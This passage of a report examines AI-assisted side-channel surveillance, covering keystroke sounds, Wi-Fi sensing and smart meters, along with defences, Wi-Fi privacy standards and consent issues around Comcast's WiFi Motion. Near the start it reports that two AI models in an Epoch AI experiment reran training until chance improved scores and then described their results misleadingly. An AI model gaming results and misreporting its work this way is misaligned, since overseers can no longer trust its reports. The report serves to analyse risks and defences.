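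Codebreaking offers a comparison that supports this expectation. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model broke the cipher in six hours, which could have taken weeks without digital tools. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, and thought AI's main contribution was persistence. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September 2026. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to work with.

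Recovering text from unlabelled clicks is a similar problem. In both cases, a wrong solution to a long message is unlikely to produce sensible text, so sensible text is evidence that the solution is right. Most other inferences in this field can't be checked this way. For example, an agent that infers from someone's breathing that they take antidepressants has no readable message to confirm it.

Agents have done much worse at inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to develop a new way of training AI models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen. Adjusted for the extra time it took, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable 5's method brought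 no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then described their results misleadingly. Newer models that probably knew the human method still failed to match it, so they also had trouble carrying out a known idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

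An adversary may not need a new method, because researchers have published many. Many of the Wi-Fi studies have no public code, but an AI agent that is good at engineering could write some of it. If the agent exaggerates its results, however, its reports would be unreliable evidence that the method works. Testing a model on near-copies of its training data can easily produce 99% accuracy in this field, and an adversary without expertise might not notice the flaw until the system failed in a new room.

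Neither experiment involved sensor signals, so both are indirect evidence. Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast and say that models would have scored far worse a year earlier, so it would be unwise to assume that agents will remain this weak.

### Why hacking is usually the better choice

Someone who wants a document from a laptop could listen to the owner type it, or break into the laptop and copy the file. Hacking gives the exact text, including everything typed before the attack began, and it works from another country. AI is making hacking easier too, so progress in AI doesn't necessarily make side channels such as typing sounds more attractive by comparison.

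In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they succeeded in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 12 of those runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Still, they are a much larger advance than anything in recent research on recognising people by Wi-Fi, where recognising someone on a return visit remains a problem.

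Real attackers also seem to be using AI for familiar kinds of hacking. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that AI had lowered attackers' costs and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, who attributes the danger to long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers can now find on a huge scale. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but probably not to change their goals.

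This evidence fits the view that attackers will mostly do more of what already works. It is less informative about side channels, because an agency that collects reports of cyberattacks would probably never hear about someone recording Wi-Fi signals from a parked car.

### Who might listen anyway

The choice also depends on what happens if the victim notices. A simple way to compare two methods is:

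Net value = pV − c − dL

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of the information, c is the cost, d is the chance of detection, and L is the loss if detected. In an invented example, the information is worth 100. Hacking succeeds 60% of the time, costs 5 and has a 30% risk of detection. Listening succeeds 20% of the time and costs 15, but has no risk of detection.

For a criminal who would lose 20 if detected, hacking is worth 49 and listening is worth 5. If better AI doubled the success rate of listening, listening would be worth 25, which is still less than hacking. For an intelligence service that would lose 500 if exposed, hacking is worth −95, so listening is the better choice even at its current success rate.

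A device that only receives sends nothing to the target and leaves no record on the target's computers. This is the main reply to the economic objection, and the memorandum released by Senator Wyden's office makes the same point about foreign intelligence services. Passive collection still carries risk, because someone may find a hidden receiver or notice the person who placed it. Some methods also aren't passive, since radar transmits its own signal and reading a phone's gyroscope requires software on the phone.

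The economic objection also assumes an outsider who can choose between methods, so it hardly applies to people who already have the signal or control the building. The Sacramento utility didn't need to hack its customers, because it already had their meter readings. A landlord, an employer or a controlling partner may likewise find it easier to use a sensor already in the room. An easy-to-use model could remove the last real obstacle for them.

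AI could also make listening more attractive to attackers relative to hacking. Horne says that AI is helping to find and fix software vulnerabilities faster than ever. If defenders eventually gain the advantage, hacking will become harder, but attackers could still listen to keystrokes because a software update can't silence a keyboard. For now, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that advances in AI change the calculation of risk for all organisations.

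According to Jacobs, Senator Ron Wyden thinks side-channel attacks will probably become more practical as signal processing improves, and that techniques pioneered by states tend to "trickle down" to commercial spies and criminals. In a letter requesting a government investigation, published by Wyden's office, he and Representative Shontel Brown add that academic researchers have rediscovered and published some of the methods. They argue that criminals, surveillance mercenaries and private investigators could therefore use them too.

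Cooper Quintin, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thinks the threat is real but extremely difficult to carry out. He doesn't think the letter should persuade "every activist" to build a SCIF, a shielded room that governments use for classified work.

Quintin and Wyden could both be right, because Quintin is describing the present and Wyden the likely future. Quintin's advice is sensible for most people today, since an activist is far more likely to lose data through a hacked phone than through the sound of a keyboard. Wyden's forecast is plausible for intelligence services and for organisations that already hold the data, but less convincing for ordinary criminals, at least while hacking remains cheap. The rarity of known cases is only weak evidence against the forecast, because victims of passive listening may never find out. Commercial tools, or criminal cases that describe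 their use, would be better evidence that the methods had spread.

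## Technical defences and their costs

A defence can act at several points between an activity and someone's use of the signal it gives off. On a video call, muting the microphone before typing keeps the clicks out of the call's audio, and a quieter keyboard weakens them. Adding fake clicks hides the real ones, and distorting each click with software changes the information it carries. If someone logs in without typing a password, a thief can't get the password from the recording, even if the thief can work out everything else the person typed.

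These defences often inconvenience someone other than the person they protect. For example, the other people on the call hear the fake clicks, and a router's owner may get slower Wi-Fi so that a visitor is harder to recognise.

### Testing against an adversary who adapts

A model trained on ordinary signals may fail on defended ones only because it was not trained on them. Adaptive testing lets the adversary record defended signals and retrain the model on them. Harrison and colleagues describe a defence that slightly warped the sound at random whenever it detected a keystroke. It reduced one recognition method's accuracy to chance but barely affected another, which used different features of the same sound. Testing only the first method would have suggested that the defence gave complete protection.

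Maurya argues that merely changing how a keyboard sounds is unlikely to protect what is typed on it, because the DECKER model already discards much of what is specific to each keyboard. The case would have to remove the differences in sound between keys, perhaps through damping or irregular resonances. Maurya suggests this as a direction for research but expects it to be hard to do without making the keyboard worse to type on.

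### Shielding, filters and distance

A shielded room surrounds equipment with metal that reflects or absorbs radio waves. A room with 60 dB of shielding lets out a millionth of the power. If the signal that escapes is far below the background noise, even a retrained model can extract very little information from it.

A shielded room needs metal over its walls, floor, ceiling and windows, and a conductive seal around its door. Cables can also carry signals out, so each one needs a filter. A filter on a power cable passes the slow alternating current that runs the equipment and blocks the faster variations that may carry data. It doesn't stop an electricity meter from recording a kettle's power use, because the meter measures all the power that the home draws.

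A shielded room suits a government office better than a home. It blocks mobile calls, lets signals escape whenever someone opens the door, and does not protect against a sensor that a landlord or partner has put inside. The occupant also has to pay for it. Even the US Army's Signal Corps rejected Bell's shielded cipher machine and relied instead on keeping eavesdroppers at a distance.

In open space, the power of a radio wave or sound falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. Distance helps against stray emissions, but much less against beamforming feedback information (BFI), which stays exact as long as a receiver can decode it. LeakyBeam still worked from 20 metres away, and few residents control that much space around their home. Sending fewer feedback reports did little to prevent identification in the Karlsruhe experiment.

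### Masking keystrokes in calls

White noise masks typing poorly because software can easily remove it. Fake keystrokes worked better in the research that Harrison and colleagues review, and they seem to annoy users least. The calling software should add them only while someone is typing, or the listener would hear typing throughout the call. The review *SoK: Acoustic Side Channels* (2023) describes a similar compromise, which adds a short burst of noise at each predicted keystroke. To test either defence convincingly, researchers would need to retrain the attacker's model on masked calls, since it might learn to recognise fake clicks drawn from a small set of recordings.

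Noise suppression removes keyboard clicks instead of covering them. Okada and colleagues recovered text from call recordings made with it switched off. They point out that users may disable it and that some services include it only in paid plans. A provider could protect more people by turning it on for everyone, though this would take more computing power and might reduce sound quality. How much protection this would give is uncertain, because their method works out the keys afresh from each recording and would adapt to whatever clicks remained.

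Muting is free and needs no such test, but it's impractical for someone who has to talk and type at once. None of these measures protects against a phone recording on the same desk.

### Slower motion readings on phones

In the study by Ji and colleagues, Android's limit of 200 motion readings a second prevented almost all recovery of unconstrained speech from a phone's gyroscope. But models trained on readings at that rate can still recognise spoken digits, so the limit does not protect words from a short list against an attacker who adapts to it.

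Sampling a phone's motion sensors more slowly shifts higher-pitched sounds to false frequencies instead of removing them. A filter that removed everything above about 20 Hz before the phone took each reading would keep most of the movement of walking or tilting and very little speech. Manufacturers would have to build in the filter and also apply it to motion readings that reach apps through the camera. Video stabilisation and some games need faster readings, so the filter would hurt developers and users by making these apps work less well.

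### Randomising the router's aim

Encrypting Wi-Fi traffic hides the contents of messages but not the way a body alters the radio waves that carry them. Han, Meng and Masouros (2026) write in *Physical-Layer Sensing Privacy via Constellation Shaping for OFDM-ISAC Systems* that scrambling the known pattern that receivers use to measure the signal isn't enough either, because an eavesdropper with suitable antennas can copy the transmission and compare it with the reflections. Their defence changes the set of signal values that the transmitter uses. In an outdoor test, it widened the gap between the eavesdropper's distance error and the legitimate receiver's from 1.29 to 1.98 metres and reduced data throughput by less than 1%. The test assumed one type of eavesdropping receiver, which the researchers don't claim is the best possible.

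Other defences add a device to the room. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* describes IRShield, a surface that keeps changing how it reflects radio waves, as well as systems that vary the transmission to imitate human movement. The household has to buy any extra device and put it in the right place.

*Physical-Layer Privacy via Randomized Beamforming Against Adversarial Wi-Fi Sensing* (Cominelli, Shahcheraghi and colleagues, 2024) describes BeamDancer, a defence that needs no extra hardware. BeamDancer adds a random amount to each angle in the BFI reports, so the router keeps changing where it aims its signal. An eavesdropper who measures channel state information (CSI) then sees changes even when nobody moves. The team ran it on an ordinary router and phone with modified internal software.

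In the main test, a person stood in one of eight places in a room, and the researchers trained a neural network to identify the place from CSI, starting from scratch at each level of randomisation. Random offsets spanning 10% of each angle's range made no difference, while offsets spanning 100% reduced the network's accuracy to chance. A second network, which looked for groups in short sequences of unlabelled measurements, also failed at 100%. A speed-measurement test is less informative because ordinary beamforming had already made the speed estimates inaccurate.

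The table gives the share of data packets that arrived. The researchers had turned off automatic resending, so in normal use many of the lost packets would still arrive, but late.

| Location | No randomisation | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Classroom | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Corridor, clear view | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 96.5% |
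| Corridor, blocked by pillars | 94.2% | 89.8% | 84.8% | 67.9% |

Cominelli and colleagues say that BeamDancer preserves legitimate traffic almost entirely. This is fair for the first three rows, but the setting that reduced the eavesdropper to guessing also lost about a third of the packets when concrete pillars stood in the way. That setting weakened the received signal by about 4 dB, to 40% of its power. Many connections in a home pass through walls, so the last row may be the best guide for distant rooms.

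BeamDancer's threat model also excludes an eavesdropper who reads the BFI reports, on the grounds that the connected device might move. LeakyBeam and the Karlsruhe network both relied on those reports. Manufacturers could add BeamDancer without changing the Wi-Fi standard, but it would reduce the speed and range of the household's Wi-Fi.

### Sensing for trusted devices only

BeamDancer also defeats sensing that the household wants, such as a fall detector. Alghisi, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Beam*, designed a system that hides the true signal from outsiders but lets trusted devices recover it. The router and the trusted device first agree on a secret number, from which both generate the same sequence of weights for the router's antennas. The router sends a cycle of transmissions, each with different weights. Leaving out noise, the receiver measures:

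M = H × W

The measured channel is M = H × W, where H is the real channel, which contains the traces of people in the room, and W holds the weights that distort it. A device that knows W can calculate H = M × W⁻¹. An eavesdropper sees only M and can't easily tell whether a person moved or the weights changed. The weights vary smoothly because an eavesdropper could average out distortions that changed much faster than a person moves.

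The team tested the system with eight standing positions in one laboratory. Without the defence, a neural network identified the right position nearly 100% of the time, and a trusted device did about as well after undoing the distortion. An eavesdropper whose network had trained on distorted signals had a median accuracy of about 22%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

However, some of the eavesdropper's networks reached 46%. An eavesdropper who could check several networks against known positions would keep the best one, so the median may understate the risk. The eavesdropper also had only two antennas, while the router had four. According to Alghisi and colleagues, an outsider needs more antennas than the router just to have enough measurements to solve for both unknowns. The test therefore doesn't show how well a better-equipped eavesdropper would do, though the calculation would still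 be hard.

The system delivered every packet at the slower Wi-Fi data rates, but almost none at the fastest, where ordinary beamforming still delivered them all. The experiment also used laboratory radios that, unlike household devices, shared a clock. Adoption would require manufacturers to agree on new fields in Wi-Fi messages. *PrivyWave* (2025) pursues the same goal for heartbeat monitoring by using motion to obscure the signal from unauthorised sensors. In its user study, those sensors made significantly larger errors, while authorised devices kept full use of the signal.

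### Differential privacy for shared Wi-Fi data

Sometimes the risk comes from an organisation that receives Wi-Fi data to analyse. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from what a program releases. The program adds random noise so that its output would be almost as likely if that record were different:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the program, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and E is any set of possible outputs. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, changing one record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. This guarantee holds against any model, including one trained on the noisy output.

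In *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025), Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues applied differential privacy to features calculated from CSI. Their method adds less noise to the parts of the signal that matter most for the intended task. They tested it on recordings of six people doing nine activities, and trained separate networks on the noisy features to infer who and where the people were.

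| Noise setting | Activity recognition (F1) | Correct identity | Correct location |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 86.4% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| ε = 1 | 81.3% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| ε = 0.5 | 78.2% | 27.1% | 29.7% |
| Random guessing | Not given | 16.7% | 20.0% |

At ε = 1, spreading the noise evenly would have lowered the activity score to 76.1%, with slightly worse privacy. In a separate test of health monitoring, the method raised the average error in breathing rate from 0.92 to 1.18 breaths a minute.

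The activity scores are hard to reconcile with the stated guarantee, which covers everything in a three-second recording, including the activity. If there are k equally likely answers, the guarantee limits the accuracy of any model to about:

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

For nine activities at ε = 1, the limit is 25%. It doesn't apply exactly, because the recordings contained up to five people and the study scored activities differently, but 81.3% still seems much too high. The noise may have been weaker than the stated ε requires. The table is therefore evidence that noise can hide identity more than activity, but it is weaker evidence of a mathematical guarantee.

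The guarantee also applies to each recording, not each person. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so an hour of three-second recordings at ε = 1 has a total of 1,200, which is too high to guarantee meaningful privacy. More precise accounting gives a smaller total, but the total still grows with each recording. The organisation that shares the data bears the loss of accuracy, and a neighbour with a receiver can still record the original signal.

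Seif, Kludze and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback*, applied the idea to BFI reports before a device sends them. In their simulations, an eavesdropper tried to sort a person's speed into four ranges. A moderate amount of randomness raised the eavesdropper's error rate from 19% to more than 50%, compared with 75% for guessing, and the router's signal kept over three-quarters of its ideal strength on average. *Path to Diversity* (2026), a primer on Wi-Fi sensing, lists this kind of protection as future work.

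The eavesdropper used a fixed calculation, so the simulations don't show what a model trained on randomised reports could recover. The basic guarantee covers only angles that fall between the same two rounding steps. A stronger version covers all angles but distorts the router's aim more. Privacy loss accumulates here too. Seif and colleagues consider 10,000 reports in ten seconds and say the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of reports. Even if each report had an ε of only 0.1, the total would be around 10, which could make an outcome about 22,000 times as likely under one set of angles as under another. They call the accumulated loss well controlled, which seems too generous for a device that sends reports all day.

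### Batteries and combined meter readings

A home battery can hide appliances from a smart meter by charging when the household uses little power and supplying power when it uses more. The meter then records:

g(t) = x(t) + b(t)

Here x(t) is the household's use and b(t) is the power going into the battery, which is negative when the battery supplies the home. If b(t) cancels every change in x(t), the reading stays flat. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, so even a small battery could supply that energy. A car that charges at 7 kilowatts for four hours uses 28 kilowatt-hours, more than many home batteries hold.

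A battery can't hide a home's monthly electricity total, because it must be charged before it can supply energy. Without solar panels, charging losses raise the total slightly, so a battery would have been little help to the Sacramento households whose monthly use looked suspicious. The owner pays for the battery and may have to give up some savings, since the cheapest times to charge aren't always the best for privacy. A battery may still reveal something whenever it becomes full or empty, so a fair test would train the observer's model on homes with batteries.

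Aggregation hides each home's readings in the total for a group. Each meter i adds a random number to its reading:

y_i = x_i + r_i, with r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N = 0

Smart meters can hide each home's electricity use by adding random numbers to their readings that sum to zero across a group of homes. The utility can then add up the altered readings to get the group's true total, which is often enough to manage the network. If the random numbers are new for each reading and cover a wide enough range, a model can't learn to remove them from one home's readings. But anyone who knows the use of every other home in the group can subtract it from the total to find the remaining home's use, so small groups offer less protection. If one meter fails, its random number is missing, so the others don't cancel and the total is wrong.

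The utility bears most of the cost, since it needs new meter software and a way to coordinate the random numbers. Customers may lose services that depend on their individual readings, such as estimates of how much power each appliance uses. The utility still needs each home's monthly total for billing, and could search those totals as the Sacramento utility did.

### Secrets that nobody types

Maurya considers strong passwords and password managers the most practical defence, because language models help little with random strings. Typing a random password can still expose it, but a password manager can fill it in instead. The user may have to type the manager's master password, which then becomes the most valuable password to overhear.

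A passkey replaces the typed password with a secret cryptographic key held on the user's device. The device uses the key to answer a new challenge from the website at each login. Because the key is never typed, even a retrained model can't recover it from the sound of typing. The user approves the login with a fingerprint, a face scan or the device's PIN. Someone who inferred the PIN from sound would normally still need the device or access to the account that stores the passkey.

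Passkeys and password managers protect accounts but leave the text of emails and documents exposed to anyone who can record the typing. Website operators must add support for passkeys, and users must set them up and keep another way into their accounts in case they lose the device.

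## Consent, Wi-Fi standards and motion-sensing routers

One person can turn on Wi-Fi sensing for everybody within range of the signal. Those people can lose privacy even though the technology takes no pictures, which is why companies and researchers often call it privacy-preserving.

### A sensor that takes no pictures

Wi-Fi sensing has potential uses that many households want. *IEEE 802.11bf Aims to Enable a New Application of WLAN Technology*, an article from IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineering body behind Wi-Fi, lists home security, entertainment, energy management, care for older people at home and assisted living. In *IEEE 802.11bf*, Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues (2023) add smart buildings and remote wellness monitoring. Wi-Fi sensing could be especially useful in bathrooms, where older people often fall but few would accept a camera.

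Tyler Lacoma of CNET, cited in The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors*, argues that presence sensing can preserve privacy better than a camera. This is fair when the alternative is a camera, because a record of movement contains no faces and would usually embarrass people less than video if it leaked. But many rooms would otherwise have no sensor at all, and in those rooms the router reduces privacy.

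Unlike a camera, which has a lens that people can notice and cover, a router looks the same whether or not it is sensing. Its signal also passes through walls, which would block a camera's view. LeakyBeam could often detect from outside whether a home was occupied.

The industry also plans to go beyond detecting motion. IEEE 802.11's *P802.11bf PAR extension request*, a project document for the sensing standard, lists makers of equipment for "behavior recognition" among the interested parties. The Wireless Broadband Alliance (WBA), an industry group that has promoted Wi-Fi sensing since 2018, wants to "strengthen the privacy and security message" to address regulators' concerns, but a better message would not change what routers measure. The alliance also plans tests that could lead to a certification programme, which might do more for privacy if it included privacy requirements.

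### What 802.11bf standardises

Companies sold Wi-Fi sensing before any standard existed. Plume, a smart-home firm, has offered it since 2020, and Linksys launched a service in 2021 but later dropped it. The IEEE 802.11bf standard, published on 26 September 2025, gives devices from different manufacturers a common way to take measurements and share them. Manufacturers do not have to support it, even in Wi-Fi 6 and Wi-Fi 7 devices.

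The IEEE standard *Enhancements for Wireless LAN Sensing* (2025) describes how devices negotiate sensing. They first exchange information about the kinds of sensing they support. One device, such as a router, then sends another a request to take part, with proposed settings that include which device will transmit and whether the other must report its results. The second device can accept, decline or suggest different settings. If it accepts, the transmitting device sends test packets, and the receiving device measures the CSI and can send it back. The arrangement lasts until one device ends it or a timer runs out.

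A phone can also have the router sense on its behalf, which is known in the standard as sensing by proxy. The router can configure a device to report only when its measurements have changed by a set amount. This would suit a motion alert and create a less detailed record than constant reporting.

The standard also covers frequencies above 45 GHz, where devices can exchange what it calls a sensing image, a map of reflections along several axes, such as distance and speed. The map isn't a photograph, but "no pictures" is less reassuring when a system can produce one.

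*Intro to Wi-Fi Sensing and IEEE 802.11bf*, by da Silva (2022), who was the standard's technical editor, states that the standard does not cover the algorithms that process the measurements for a particular application. The same measurements could therefore be used to turn off the lights in an empty room or to try to recognise people by their walk.

Standardisation could make both kinds of program more common. Before 802.11bf, few devices allowed anyone to extract CSI. Braga and colleagues expect the standard to make CSI readable across devices from different manufacturers and to make gait recognition more repeatable. They also expect manufacturers to build learned models into the devices' internal software. They leave privacy and anonymisation to future work, although the Karlsruhe researchers had called for protection in the standard.

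The privacy measures in 802.11bf mainly concern messages between devices. The standard defines encrypted versions of the sensing requests and reports. A router's security settings also determine whether devices that haven't joined its network must agree on encryption keys before it will sense with them. These measures can keep an outsider from reading a report or starting a session. They don't give a person in the room a way to refuse sensing, because only devices take part in the negotiation, and the person's body still reflects radio waves if their laptop declines to take part.

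### What 802.11bi encrypts

IEEE 802.11bi, published on 23 October 2026, is a privacy amendment to the Wi-Fi standard. The IEEE 802.11 group that wrote it explains in *IEEE P802.11-TASK GROUP BI (EPP) MEETING UPDATE* that complying with the earlier standard did not sufficiently protect users from tracking and profiling. A phone that joins a network sends details about its configuration, and the combination can be distinctive enough to recognise the phone later. *Wi-Fi* (2025), an overview of the technology, explains that 802.11bi lets the phone and router agree on encryption keys earlier, so they can encrypt the messages containing these details.

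The group also approved a way for a phone to change its network address during a connection. The adversary in the Karlsruhe threat model could use a phone's identifier to put a name to a recording, and changing the address could make this harder. It would not alter the traces the person's body leaves in the signal.

Beamforming feedback information (BFI) is the channel report that LeakyBeam and the Karlsruhe network used. The group's *TGbi Requirements Tracking* (Ansley, 2022) shows that it decided to encrypt BFI but did not adopt requirements to stop outsiders from sensing.

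| Proposed requirement | Outcome in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Optional encrypted versions of beamforming and CSI reports | Approved in July |
| Separate network addresses for a device's sensing and its data traffic | Failed in September |
| Protection against eavesdroppers who use sensing transmissions to do their own sensing | Withdrawn |

The second proposal came close to approval, which required at least 75% of the votes for and against. In an informal poll the day before the formal vote, 13 members were in favour and five against, or 72% in favour. The document gives no reason for the withdrawal of the third proposal. The 802.11bf group had discussed a similar question that year. In *Offline sensing security requirements session*, an email to the group, an organiser who signed as Mike reported a consensus that adopting security measures for the radio signal itself made no sense until members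 understood the threats.

Encrypted BFI was still part of 802.11bi in March 2025. In *11bi D1.0 editorial comments*, technical editor Huang (2025) described it as one of the amendment's new features. Comments on the same draft (IEEE 802.11, 2025) mention encrypted reports for both Wi-Fi 6 and Wi-Fi 7. The group produced five more drafts before publication, so the details may have changed. According to IEEE 802.11, IEEE normally makes its Wi-Fi standards free six months after publication, so this one would become free around April 2027.

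The encryption works only if both devices support it. *TX Capablities of Robust Beamforming*, a proposal from two Apple engineers (Kneckt and Sun, 2025), would require the phone to encrypt its reports if it declares that it can send encrypted reports and the router declares that it can receive them. The router would then have to discard any unencrypted reports. If either device doesn't declare support, the phone would send its reports unencrypted.

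In one common procedure, a device must reply within about 16 microseconds of the router's test packet in the 5 GHz band. Kneckt and Sun warned that some devices might not be able to encrypt a report that quickly. Some existing devices may therefore be unable to add the encryption through a software update. Kneckt and Sun proposed letting devices declare support separately for a slower procedure, in which the router sends another message before it expects the report.

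Older devices can continue to leak information even in a home with a new router. Comcast, a large US internet provider, says that its average customer connects 36 devices. If each had an independent 90% chance of supporting encrypted reports, the chance that all 36 did would be:

0.9³⁶ ≈ 2%

The calculation is rough because some devices never send such reports and people often replace several devices at once. But even one old television that sends unencrypted reports could reveal that somebody is moving nearby. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) explores a software change that would make the reports more private without breaking the current standard. Manufacturers might be able to offer it on devices that can't encrypt their reports.

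Encryption would still make an outsider's task much harder in some cases. Without readable BFI, the outsider would have to measure the signal directly, which worked much less well from a distance in the LeakyBeam study, though a better measurement method might improve on that result. *Path to Diversity* also warns that attackers could use the directional beams of sensing routers to detect people through walls.

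A router has to read the reports to aim its signal, so encrypting them does not stop whoever controls its software from using them for sensing. That could be the manufacturer, an internet provider or a landlord.

### Sensing in 6G

Mobile networks may raise the same problem outside the home. The International Telecommunication Union's 2023 framework for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, lists combined sensing and communication as one of six intended uses. It sets goals but does not specify how networks must carry out sensing or protect privacy.

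A household can turn off its router, but people in a street have no control over the phone company's transmitters. Leaving their phones at home wouldn't help if the network could detect their bodies directly. Asking everyone in range for consent would be impractical, so protection would have to come mostly from limits on what operators measure, keep and share. These limits would be easier to include before the equipment is built.

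### Comcast's WiFi Motion

Comcast launched WiFi Motion, a motion-sensing feature for home routers, in 2025. On 18 August 2026, it began a much wider launch as part of a free service for customers with a recent router. The Next Web reports that this will bring the feature to tens of millions of devices.

The motion-sensing feature from Xfinity, Comcast's internet brand, measures how much something disrupts the signal between the router and up to three stationary connected devices, such as thermostats or speakers. The customer's app can send an alert when the feature detects movement, and it also shows live activity and a list of past events. Xfinity warns on its support page that a home's layout and building materials can limit detection, and it does not guarantee performance.

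WiFi Motion is off by default. To activate it, the customer has to choose it in the app, accept the service agreement and privacy policy, and select the devices. This safeguard keeps Comcast from collecting motion records from every customer merely by supplying the router. Alex Blake of TechRadar worries that a future update could turn the feature on by default. There is no evidence that Comcast plans this, but customers who don't want a sensor still have to trust the company not to do it.

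Comcast says WiFi Motion doesn't identify anyone or track individuals' precise movements. This is plausible for the present feature, since nothing in Comcast's description suggests that it collects labelled recordings of people or tries to recognise anyone.

Motion data can identify someone without a recognition model. If a customer lives alone, a record of movement at three in the morning is almost certainly about that customer, whose name is on the account. In a larger household, a motion alert when only one person should be home also points to that person.

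Comcast's terms allow it to disclose information from WiFi Motion to third parties "without further notice" in connection with a law enforcement investigation or proceeding, a dispute involving Comcast, or a court order or subpoena. Since the terms list court orders and subpoenas separately, the first two situations appear to cover some disclosures without either. If a customer sued Comcast, the company might be able to use that customer's motion records in the case.

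Schneier (2026), in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors*, calls the feature "a great surveillance tool" and quotes a news report that describes the disclosure clause as the biggest privacy concern. The quotation leaves out the words "Subject to applicable law", which begin the sentence on Comcast's support page. Under that condition, a law that bars a disclosure would override the permission in the terms, so customers can't tell from the terms alone when Comcast would hand over their records.

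Comcast also says that it doesn't monitor the motion or alerts. This doesn't conflict with the disclosure clause, because a company can store records without looking at them. The Register, cited in The Next Web, points out that Comcast doesn't specify what information it might disclose. A yearly count of alerts would reveal little, but a minute-by-minute history could show when a family is asleep or away. Comcast could answer much of the criticism by stating what data it keeps, for how long, and whether it can read them.

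### Guests, children, tenants and neighbours

Consent is meaningful only if people know about the sensing, understand roughly what it reveals and can refuse it without giving up something important. A customer who turns on WiFi Motion knows about the sensing and can refuse it freely, but may not understand what it reveals. Other people in range may not even know about it, and may have no way to understand or refuse it.

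A guest doesn't see the activation screen, and the steps Xfinity describes don't include notifying anyone else in the home. The terms make the customer solely responsible for complying with the law. Turning off a phone wouldn't prevent the guest from being detected, because the system senses motion between the router and fixed devices.

The harm to a dinner guest is usually small, since the host can already see them. It is greater for a babysitter or cleaner who works while the customer is out, because the app can show when they move about and when they seem to stop. They could refuse the job if they knew, but that is a lot to give up to avoid a sensor. A sign by the door or a message to phones that join the Wi-Fi would at least let them ask the customer to turn the sensing off.

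Parents normally make such decisions for young children, and an alert when a toddler gets up at night could prevent an accident. However, WiFi Motion has a setting that filters out movement by animals of about 40 pounds (18 kg) or less, which is roughly the weight of a five-year-old. Xfinity warns that the system can't always distinguish children that small from pets. A parent who turns the setting on to avoid alerts about the dog may therefore get none about the child, although the movement still appears in the live view.

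A teenager may not want motion sensing at home, even if it works well. It might be reasonable for a parent to want to know about movement downstairs at two in the morning, and for a teenager to want to get a glass of water without creating a record. Parental permission makes the sensor easier to justify for safety, but it doesn't mean the teenager has consented.

A tenant's privacy depends mostly on who controls the internet account. A tenant with their own account can leave motion sensing off. If the landlord supplies the internet, the landlord may have the app and could see when the tenant is home. Comcast's terms limit the service to the customer's "own lawful, residential purposes", but the tenant may never have seen those terms and may have no way to check the settings. A clause in the lease would give the tenant notice, but a tenant with few other places to live could hardly refuse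 it. Encrypting the reports wouldn't help, because the landlord would be using the system as an authorised customer.

Neighbours behind a shared wall have the least control. Xfinity suggests high sensitivity, which can detect a movement as small as the wave of a hand, for detached houses. It suggests medium sensitivity for homes that share a wall, especially if the sensing devices are close to it, and low sensitivity for flats that share several. The company says this helps avoid irrelevant alerts, but the advice implies that the system can detect people next door.

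The customer can't be sure which side of the wall a movement came from, so a single alert reveals little about the neighbour. But if the customer is away and alerts arrive at the same time every morning, they may show when the neighbour gets up. Lower sensitivity would protect the neighbour, but Xfinity warns that the customer may then miss some meaningful movement. The customer, who chooses the setting, therefore has little reason to lower it.

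A message to phones that join the network would not reach the neighbour, who has no reason to join. Comcast could instead ask during activation whether the home shares walls and, if so, limit the system's sensitivity. The system would then detect less next door whether or not the neighbour knew about it, but the neighbour would still not have consented.

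## Whether the law covers an inference

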